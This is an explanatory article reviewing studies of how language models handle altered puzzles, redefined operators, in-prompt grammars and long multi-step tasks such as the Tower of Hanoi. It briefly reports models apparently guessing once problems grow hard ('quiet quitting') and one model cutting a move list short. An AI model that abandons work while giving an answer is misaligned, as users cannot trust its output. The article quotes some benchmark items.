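- One uses the digits 1 to 9 once each, with the first six consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc-def)/(ghi)$. The key gives 1/36, but $(2\cdot3\cdot5 - 1\cdot4\cdot6)/(7\cdot8\cdot9)$ is 1/84.
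- One asks for the least value of $a+b$ when $b$ can be any number above 1, so there is no least value.

A model that reasons correctly about these problems loses marks for it.

Cutting the reasoning short doesn't look like a good remedy either. When Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered competition problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its score on the originals fell from 73% to 29%.

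### The possibility of a typing error

Someone who sees a famous puzzle with one odd detail may reasonably suspect a typing mistake and answer the usual version, which is often what the writer wanted.

This objection is strong for some of the altered puzzles. In one from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, three ants stand on the corners of a triangle, and all of them "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is that they have no chance of colliding. Several models answered 3/4, which is correct if each ant picks a direction at random, and one response stated that interpretation explicitly. I think that reading is defensible, since a random pick requires more than one option. The objection is weaker for the puzzle about infertile rabbits, because nobody types "permanently infertile" by accident.

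Yan and colleagues tested the objection. In one of their problems, two cars set off from cities 300 kilometres apart, and the model must work out when they will meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. The Chinese versions differ by a single character, which could easily look like a typing error, so the researchers repeated the test with an added opening line to guarantee that the problems were correct and instruct the model to follow their literal meaning.

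The guarantee raised the average score on the altered problems from about 21% to 26%, compared with 73% on the originals. OpenAI's o1 gained the most, going from 30% to 41%. Even when the prompt also included the original problem and its solution as an example, o1 reached only 49%. Suspected typing errors therefore explain some of these early-2025 models' failures, but probably not most, because most failures remained after the guarantee had removed any good reason to assume an error and answer the usual puzzle.

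Two other studies found similarly modest gains. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, in three different wordings, that the altered competition problems contained no typing errors. Its score on them rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five small open models not to use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions, and their scores rose by 5 to 10 points.

Insisting on the literal meaning can also lower accuracy. With the guarantee, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on Yan and colleagues' original problems fell from 82% to 44%. Models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair because the problem didn't define "fair".

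When something in a question looks like a mistake, it is better to answer the question as written and mention the possible mistake. This also applies outside puzzles. If a shop's refund policy allows 13 days where most allow 14, an assistant that silently changes the number to 14 misstates the policy.

### People and newer models

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in this group of studies and compares them with people. It takes 30 riddles and removes the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation.

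Nine models answered every riddle ten times with reasoning off, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation. A hundred adults answered six riddles each.

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy to answer as written, even though the question "How is this possible?" suggests a trick. But they don't show how well people do when they already know the original. Participants solved only half of the originals, and the researchers excluded the few responses from people who recognised a riddle, so most participants had no old answer to recall.

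When Fascendini and colleagues gave nine models the first 40% of each original riddle, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Across the nine models, better recall of a riddle was associated with more correct answers to the original and fewer to the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than Opus on the altered riddles despite recalling as many of the originals, so a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't necessarily repeat its original answer. Fascendini and colleagues don't establish why Gemini did better.

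The leading models at the end of 2026 are newer than any of these, and it is hard to predict from these scores how they would do with reasoning turned on. Reasoning removed most of GPT-5.4's errors on the ordering problems and might help as much with riddles, but it nearly halved Qwen3-32B's score on the altered puzzles. The trend among older models is encouraging. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 18% of the 97 trivial puzzles, and the later Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 63%.

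## Following redefined symbols and newly supplied rules

When a model gives the old answer to an altered puzzle, it may have recalled the original, treated the change as a typing error, or looked for a trick. Redefining a symbol leaves fewer possible explanations for a wrong answer. If a prompt defines "+" as subtraction, then 5 + 3 is 2. An answer of 8 almost certainly comes from the meaning of "+" learned in training, since a random error would rarely produce exactly 8.

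Unlike the premise that all mammals walk, a definition also can't be false, so a model has no grounds for rejecting it. Redefinitions are common in practice. Contracts give everyday words special meanings, and languages such as Python let programmers decide what "+" does to a new type of object.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023), an early study of this kind, tested models on addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "37" means three nines and seven. To add 37 and 25, you first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, but a model that uses base 10 instead gets 62. Models did consistently worse on altered tasks like this one than on the ordinary versions.

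*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that such problems state the changed condition in full, so a model only has to reason forwards from it. Its authors see this as a weakness in a test of causal reasoning, which should also require a model to infer hidden facts from what happened. Stating the condition in full is an advantage when testing whether a model follows its premises, because nothing is hidden.

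Models have seen far less base-9 than base-10 arithmetic in training, so a low score on base-9 problems could come from lack of practice as easily as from defaulting to base 10. To separate these explanations, a tester has to compare a model's performance on a familiar symbol that has a new meaning with its performance on an unfamiliar symbol.

### A programming language with swapped operators

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with a small version of the programming language C. The prompt contains the rules for the whole language, and the model has to work out what a program does under them. The benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, has a standard version of the rules and two altered ones.

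The swapped version exchanges the meanings within six pairs of operators: plus and minus, times and divide, < and >, <= and >=, "equal" and "not equal", and "and" and "or". The other altered version replaces the operators and keywords with characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script, and the rules give these characters the standard meanings.

Take this three-line program, in which * is the sign for multiplication:

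```
x = 7;
y = x + 3;
z = y * 2;
```

Under the standard rules, y is 10 and z is 20. Under the swapped rules, + subtracts and * divides, so y is 4 and z is 2. If a model gives 20 for z, it has applied neither change. An answer of 8 means it has applied only the new meaning of +, and 5 means it has applied only the new meaning of *. With unfamiliar characters in place of the usual symbols, the second line would look something like "y ◊ x ∆ 3", and y would again be 10.

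The rules are in formal notation. A rule for the swapped plus sign could look like this:

$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 - v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma\rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

The condition is above the line, and the step it allows is below. The symbol σ stands for the current values of the program's variables. So if $v_3$ is $v_1$ minus $v_2$, the expression $v_1 + v_2$ in the program becomes $v_3$. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two such notations. The "small-step" notation has 78 rules for very small operations, and the K notation covers the language with 36 coarser rules.

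A model could fail simply because it can't read the notation, so the models were first tested on multiple-choice questions that matched single rules with descriptions in English. Most models scored close to 100%, including on the altered rules. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini, which scored 80% to 90% on one type of question.

The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. The table shows results for some of the 11 models, giving the percentage of 162 short programs, typically about 19 lines long, for which each model got every value right. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

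| Model | Standard rules, small-step | New symbols, small-step | Swapped operators, small-step | Swapped operators, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer | 25 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain of thought | 77 | 48 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 3 | 21 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 79 |
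| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 | 97 |

Writing out a chain of thought tripled Llama's score under the standard rules but did not raise it under the swapped ones. The three other non-reasoning models also stayed at 8% or below with swapped operators when they wrote out their reasoning. A model that ran the programs with the operators' ordinary meanings would score about this low, since nearly every program presumably contains at least one swapped operator. Writing out the steps would then only make the model carry out the wrong operations more accurately. Counting how many wrong answers match the ordinary meanings would test this explanation.

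The models are unlikely to have interpreted the swap as a mistake, because exchanging six pairs of operators throughout a set of rules is too consistent to look accidental. The prompt also includes a solved example in which the operator for addition combines 10 and 23 to give 33, so the swapped version apparently showed a minus sign producing 33.

### Conflict and novelty

With a chain of thought, Llama got 48% of the programs right when the operators were unfamiliar characters and 2% when familiar operators had swapped meanings. So it could look up and apply a definition about half the time when the symbol had no earlier meaning. Most of the other models show the same pattern, which suggests that they fail on swapped operators mainly because the old meanings interfere, and less because new rules are hard to use.

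The comparison isn't perfectly clean, though, because swapped rules use the same signs in two ways. In the rule shown above, the minus sign over the line has its ordinary mathematical meaning, while the plus sign under it is a symbol in the program. A model has to keep these uses apart both when it reads the rules and when it writes "7 + 3" in its own notes. Unfamiliar characters don't create this confusion. QwQ 32B's results show how much such details can matter. It ran the standard programs almost perfectly whether the rules were in K notation or small-step notation. With swapped operators, it got 71% of the programs right in K notation and only 7% in small-step notation, a gap that a fixed tendency to read "+" as addition wouldn't explain.

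Thimmaiah and colleagues also asked models to list, in order, the rules that apply to a short piece of code in which no variable changes until the end. Swapping the operators usually lowered scores less on this task than on predicting values. In small-step notation, QwQ's score fell from 49% to 44% when it listed rules, but from 98% to 7% when it predicted values. However, o3-mini still fell from 93% to 65% in the K version of the rule-listing task. The drops may usually be smaller because having to name a rule makes a model look it up, but the simpler code may also explain the difference.

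Further evidence that conflict has a cost of its own comes from a test with ordinary words. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, adapted the Stroop task, in which people have to name the colour of the ink in which a conflicting colour word is printed. A typical prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The correct answer is "forest", and the tempting one is "hospital". In the control version, a fairly neutral word such as "class" takes the place of "doctor". Both versions require the model to use an odd new definition, but only the first has a strong old association to overcome. Wang measures the interference as

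$$\Delta = \left[\log\frac{P(\text{forest})}{P(\text{hospital})}\right]_{\text{class}} - \left[\log\frac{P(\text{forest})}{P(\text{hospital})}\right]_{\text{doctor}},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each answer.

The average ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the 11 versions of small open models that Wang tested, so the old association typically cut the odds of the correct answer by a factor of about 4 to 15. This doesn't always change the answer. In the doctor example, Gemma 2 2B still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so a test that only counted correct answers would have found no interference.

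In three of Wang's four groups of words, interference was greater when the model had a stronger initial preference for the tempting answer. The exception was opposites, such as "small" redefined as "big". Opposites also caused the least interference on average, which is slightly at odds with the operator results, since plus and minus are opposites too. However, the prompts about opposites asked for a synonym instead of a related word, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

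These results are a reason to introduce a new term in a prompt instead of redefining an old one. A shop that doesn't process returns on Fridays, Saturdays or Sundays would do better to define "closed days" than to say that "weekend" includes Friday. An ordinary term is a better choice than rare characters, which also lowered most scores in Thimmaiah and colleagues' test.

They checked whether this happened only because a model's tokenizer splits rare characters into many tokens. When they used symbols that each take up a single token, GPT-4o mini's score with a chain of thought fell from 22% to 19% in small-step notation and from 18% to 17% in K. In the main results, the same model scored 38% in K with the original characters, so this check is only rough, but it gives no sign that splitting was the problem.

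### Longer programs and full traces

Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores come from short programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used 165 longer ones that a language model had translated from C++, and 165 very long and convoluted ones that a program had generated at random. These are the results for the two best models, in percent, with the rules in small-step notation:

| Typical length | Gemini 2.5 Pro: standard | New symbols | Swapped | GPT-5-mini: standard | New symbols | Swapped |
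|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 lines | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| 106 lines | 94 | 93 | 87 | 95 | 90 | 65 |
| 794 lines | 69 | 47 | 39 | 55 | 23 | 17 |

Swapping the operators lowered Gemini's accuracy by 1 point on the short programs and 30 on the longest. Using unfamiliar characters, which have no old meanings, lowered it by 22 points on the longest programs, so only the remaining 8 points are clear evidence of conflict with the old meanings. The corresponding figure for GPT-5-mini is 6 points. In K notation, conflict appears to matter more for Gemini, which got 49% right with new symbols and 26% with swapped operators.

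These figures probably understate the effect of conflict, because the unfamiliar characters roughly doubled the number of tokens in a program, which made the task harder in another way. Even so, much of the difficulty with long programs seems to come from applying any unfamiliar rules many times.

The lowest scores in the study are for full execution traces, in which the model must list every rule it applies and the value of every variable after each step. Only four of the 11 models got any traces completely right, and the best score was 35%. These low scores are little evidence of trouble with redefinition, because Gemini, which had the best score, got 35% both with swapped operators and with new symbols, and 32% under the standard rules. One mistake makes the whole trace wrong, so a model that was right 95% of the time at each step would score about as low on traces of 20 steps, a typical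 length for the short programs.

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on associations from training instead of the supplied rules, and that following such rules is a largely unsolved problem. The first claim holds for most of the models they tested. The second is too strong for short programs, where swapping the symbols' meanings barely affected a model from 2025. It's more reasonable for programs of several hundred lines, though the best model also got about three in ten of those wrong when the symbols had their usual meanings.

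### Redefinitions in logic questions and ordinary sentences

Somewhat newer models still occasionally revert to standard meanings. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 30 questions about digital logic, where AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". In one question, the models had to simplify AB + A′B with AB redefined as A + B.

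Under that definition, the expression becomes "A or B, or not A or B", which is always true. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B, which is correct under the standard meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the definition here, but it rejected another question's definition of a NAND gate (a circuit component whose output is normally 0 only when both inputs are 1) and used the standard one.

On the questions with redefinitions, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 86% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71%. Judging by these percentages, there were only about seven such questions, so each is worth 14 points, and Thota and colleagues scored only one answer per model to each question. The errors show that these models, all from late 2025, can still ignore an explicit definition. But with so few answers, we can't tell how often they do so or whether they had improved on the models in the programming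 test.

A model can also accept a definition and then abandon it because of something later in the prompt. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, studied this in one open model, Qwen2.5-14B, with 870 word pairs. For example, they told it to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then gave it the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray…" to complete. Across the pairs, the redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%.

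But when an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the question, the model went back to preferring the usual word. The same sentence had little effect when there was no redefinition.

This may not be an error. An instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" still allows the writer to use the word "mouse", and the sentence about crumbs suggests that the writer does. A person might well draw the same conclusion. The result is more worrying for someone who defines a term at the top of a long prompt and doesn't notice that a later paragraph uses it in its everyday sense.

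### Grammars supplied in the prompt

New rules can be hard to follow even when they don't conflict with anything. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, tested this by giving models a made-up grammar and a string of symbols, and asking whether the grammar can produce the string. A very small grammar of this kind could look like this:

- S → X Y
- X → V W
- Y → W V
- V → dax
- W → lum

An arrow means that you may replace the symbol on the left with what is on the right. Starting from S, you get X Y, then V W W V, then "dax lum lum dax", so the answer for that string is yes. For "lum dax lum dax", the answer is no, because every string starts with what V produces, which is always "dax".

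The actual grammars in the test are much harder, because a symbol may have many possible replacements. A string of five symbols can be divided into two parts in four places, and any part longer than one symbol can be divided again, so the model has to search through combinations. The work required by the standard method grows in proportion to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes eight times as much work.

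Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars, each with up to 500 branching rules (such as S → X Y), and strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested eight models in April and May 2025. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 70%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini at 63% and o4-mini at 59%. The other five scored between 48% and 54%.

These averages hide a steep decline. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but accuracy dropped quickly once strings were between 5 and 15 symbols long. With close to 500 branching rules, every model performed at or below chance. As strings got longer, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano answered yes more often, and at 50 symbols they accepted almost everything. GPT-4.1 mostly answered no at every length.

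In their written reasoning, the GPT-4.1 models often used the correct method on easy problems, trying to derive the string from the rules. On harder ones, they turned to shortcuts, such as judging by the string's length or by how many ways there were to produce a particular symbol. One model correctly rejected a string, but only because the string lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar at all. When Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the responses into derivations and guesses, the share of derivations peaked at short strings and fell rapidly as the strings got longer.

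The length of the models' reasoning also peaked early, at roughly a tenth of their limits, and then declined as the strings grew. OpenAI doesn't show the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but its length followed the same pattern, so Petty and colleagues infer that these models were guessing too. They call this "quiet quitting".

A model that reasons less isn't always guessing, since some strings can be ruled out quickly. The strings that should get a "no" were random sequences of symbols, and a model might spot an impossible combination without a full search. But accuracy fell along with the amount of reasoning, so the models can't have found reliable disproofs very often.

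A later, related study by the same research group, *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026), had models translate between pairs of invented languages using a grammar and vocabulary in the prompt. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy again fell sharply as grammars grew towards several thousand rules, and fell less steeply as sentences got longer.

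Some unusual features of the invented languages made no difference. Fewer than 1% of the world's languages put the object first and the subject last, but GPT-5 translated into a language with that order about as well as into one with English word order. So it could follow a rule that went against the usual pattern in its training data, at least when the words were new and so had no associations.

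The writing system mattered much more. GPT-5 did best when the target language used the Latin alphabet, worse with Cyrillic, worse still with Hebrew letters, and very badly when the Hebrew letters had vowel marks. It also had trouble when verbs changed their endings to match the subject in the target language but not in the source language. The most common mistakes across the models were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, inventing a word, and leaving a word untranslated. These look more like failures to find or copy the right entry in a long list than failures to understand the rules.

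## Carrying out many steps without an error

To test whether a grammar can produce a string, a model has to search for a sequence of rules that works. When a model runs a program, the program fixes the order of the steps, but the model can still get a step wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses "planning" for deciding on the steps and "execution" for carrying them out. For example, checking 300 invoices against a price list takes almost no planning, but a model fails the task if it misreads one price.

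### Choosing which premises to combine

When a prompt contains many rules, several often apply at once, and most don't help answer the question. Finding a sequence of rules that reaches the conclusion is called proof search. If three rules apply at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, studied proof search in GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's models of the time. One of their problems, made with the PrOntoQA generator, includes these premises:

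- Fae is a cat.
- Each cat is a carnivore.
- Every carnivore is not herbivorous.
- Carnivores are mammals.
- Mammals are vertebrates.

The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. Once a model has worked out that Fae is a carnivore, it can apply either of the two rules about carnivores. One answers the question. The other gives "Fae is a mammal", which is just as valid, but the steps that follow from it are about vertebrates and never about Fae's diet.

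Saparov and He had a program translate each sentence of the models' reasoning into logic so they could check every step. The best models were good at single steps, even when the premises were fictional or false. But when several valid steps were available, they sometimes took the wrong one, and then often failed to complete the proof and answered incorrectly. This happened much less when the premises were true in the real world, so knowledge from training was probably guiding the choice. The problem persisted when the prompt included worked examples of a systematic search.

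Chains of this sort no longer give the best models much trouble, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect score on the QMFOL problems showed.

Logic grid puzzles can require much more search, because a solver may have to assume something, follow it to a contradiction and go back. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 of them. In a small one, Arnold, Eric and Peter live in a row of three houses. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). The clues amount to this:

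- Neither Arnold nor the photographer lives in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk and Arnold drinks water.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
- The milk drinker does not live in the second house.

Someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, so the milk drinker isn't in the first house. The last clue then leaves only the third house, so Eric lives there and the cook lives in the second. Arnold can't live in the first house, so he is the cook. That leaves Peter in the first house as the tea drinker and gardener, and Eric is the photographer.

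This puzzle can be solved without guessing. A puzzle with $N$ houses and $M$ attributes has $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements, which is 216 for this puzzle and about $10^{17}$ for one with six houses and six attributes. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that some models solved, grouped by the number of possible arrangements.

| Model | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
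|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did far better than the others on all but the smallest puzzles. Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and took the best result, which may partly explain its lead over DeepSeek-R1 on the largest puzzles. An early version of o1 wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning for every dead end that a conventional solver hit in the same puzzle. Past about 30 dead ends, its reasoning stopped getting longer as the puzzles got harder.

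GPT-4o solved 31.7% of all the puzzles in one attempt, and 69.1% at least once in 128 attempts. Taking a majority vote over the attempts solved only 37.6%. Since a program can easily check a finished grid against the clues, someone with puzzles like these could get close to 69.1% by checking each attempt. For the largest puzzles, 128 attempts produced a right answer only 7% of the time.

These scores are nearly two years old, and the leading models at the end of 2026 would presumably do better, but models still had a limit in the spring. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles with adjustable difficulty, including Sudoku, graph colouring and the Rubik's Cube (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models did well on easy versions, but beyond a level of difficulty that varied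 by puzzle, their accuracy dropped quickly, often by more than half.

### Horizon length

Even with no choices to make, a long task gives a model many chances to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$. Its chance of getting $t$ steps right in a row is $p^t$, by the same multiplication as in pass^k. To find the number of steps $H$ at which this chance has fallen to some level $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

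$$H \ln p = \ln s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of $s = 0.5$ and an accuracy of 99% per step, the horizon length is $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.99$, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until the chance of no error falls to 50% | Until it falls to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving from 98% to 99% looks minor on a single-step test, but it doubles the length of task a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem slower than it is.

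The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, regardless of how the earlier steps went, and that the model never fixes a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. Real models can violate both assumptions. A model that notices and fixes its errors can complete more steps than the formula predicts, and a model whose accuracy declines along the way will complete fewer.

### Following a plan that the prompt supplies

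To measure execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn of the conversation, the user names a word, and the model looks up its value and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "chair" is −7 and "river" is 40, and the user names them in that order, the correct answers are 12, 5 and 45.

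Qwen3-32B, answering without any reasoning, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have made no mistakes by then in 86% of runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones in the same family, although the task required no extra knowledge that a larger model might have.

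The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't simply the effect of carrying errors forward. For example, a model that wrongly answered 6 after "chair" would get credit for answering 46 after "river".

One possible cause is the growing length of the conversation. Another is that the model's own mistakes, which stay in the conversation, make further mistakes more likely. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers in the same format that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

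Both causes mattered. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect with a clean history, but their accuracy, like that of the smaller models, fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue text, since another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a page of wrong sums.

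Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their training rewards right answers instead of likely text, or because they reason about each turn afresh. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers, and removing the earlier turns from the prompt also helped models without reasoning. Telling those models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. For a long job, it may therefore be safer to give a model the current state and the next instruction than the whole record of its work.

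Sinha and colleagues also measured how many values a model could add up in a single response while staying right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the horizon formula, 120 values corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per step, and 2,176 to about 99.99%. But a model can add numbers in any order and in separate groups, so GPT-5's result is weaker evidence about tasks in which every step depends on the one before.

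### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, that size was about seven or eight disks for the models that failed earliest. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they were well below their limit on output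 length. Petty and colleagues found the same decline in reasoning on long strings in their grammar test.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy didn't improve, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The result was the same on Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding into an empty cell or jumping over a checker of the other colour. Finding an algorithm should take far more work than following one, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models are limited in following logical steps.

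Sinha and colleagues interpret the same evidence differently. They argue that because the models made many correct moves before their first mistake, the models must already have been able to work out what to do, and telling them again could hardly help. On this view, the test shows a failure of execution and provides little evidence about planning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, makes three objections:

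- **Output length.** A written move takes about ten tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out of room at 12 or 13 disks. Some models also cut their lists short on purpose. One broke off "to avoid making this too long".
- **Impossible puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs. The study nevertheless counted these puzzles as failures.
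- **Another way to answer.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, four models did so with very high accuracy.

The objection about River Crossing is right. The objection about length explains little because, as Lawsen acknowledges, most models failed before nine disks, well short of the limit. The programs show that the models have learned the algorithm, or at least memorized a very common piece of code, but not that they could write out the 32,767 moves themselves. Lawsen also ran only a few trials.

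Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. To remove the problem of length, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

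By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a River Crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The solvable puzzle it struggled with most had only five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because a boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and nobody ever leaves their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, very few sequences of crossings work. So the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is to plan.

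Shojaee and colleagues answer the main criticisms in a revised version of their paper. They dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and point out that the models they tested already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They also dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They say length can't explain the failures on the remaining ones, because the first error usually comes early. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255.

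They also tested whether the failures came from randomness in how models choose words. DeepSeek-R1 still failed with the randomness turned off, and did slightly worse at eight disks. This rules out unlucky word choices as the main cause, but a model that always picks the most likely word can still make mistakes, so small errors could still have built up.

Critics had suggested that supplying the algorithm made no difference only because the models had memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that supplying it also made no difference in Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. They compare letting models write programs to letting a student use software in a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out.

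That comparison is fair for a study of what a model can do by itself, but someone who needs the moves would do better to ask for the program. Both sides can accept that these models could state the rule as code but couldn't apply it 255 times in a row. Much of the rest of the dispute is about whether to call that a failure of reasoning.

### Sharp drops and small errors

Utsho and colleagues expected genuine reasoning to get worse gradually as problems grow, and took sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching. The horizon formula shows why a sudden drop is weak evidence for this. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes one random error in a thousand moves would do well on small puzzles and then fail within a few disks:

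| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which suggests an error rate of at most a few in a thousand moves. At that rate, a first error at around move 40 with eight disks would be unusual. The model got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Its accuracy per move evidently depended on the puzzle's size.

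Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that assuming independent errors at a constant rate fits the results of long, repetitive tasks badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight such tasks with about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi task, the models had to give the first $c$ moves for ten disks. Accuracy collapsed as $c$ grew, even though the models received a simple rule for choosing the disk. The disk's number is the position, counted from the right, of the rightmost 1 in the move's number written in binary. The first seven moves (1, 10, 11, 100, 101, 110 and 111) therefore use disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1.

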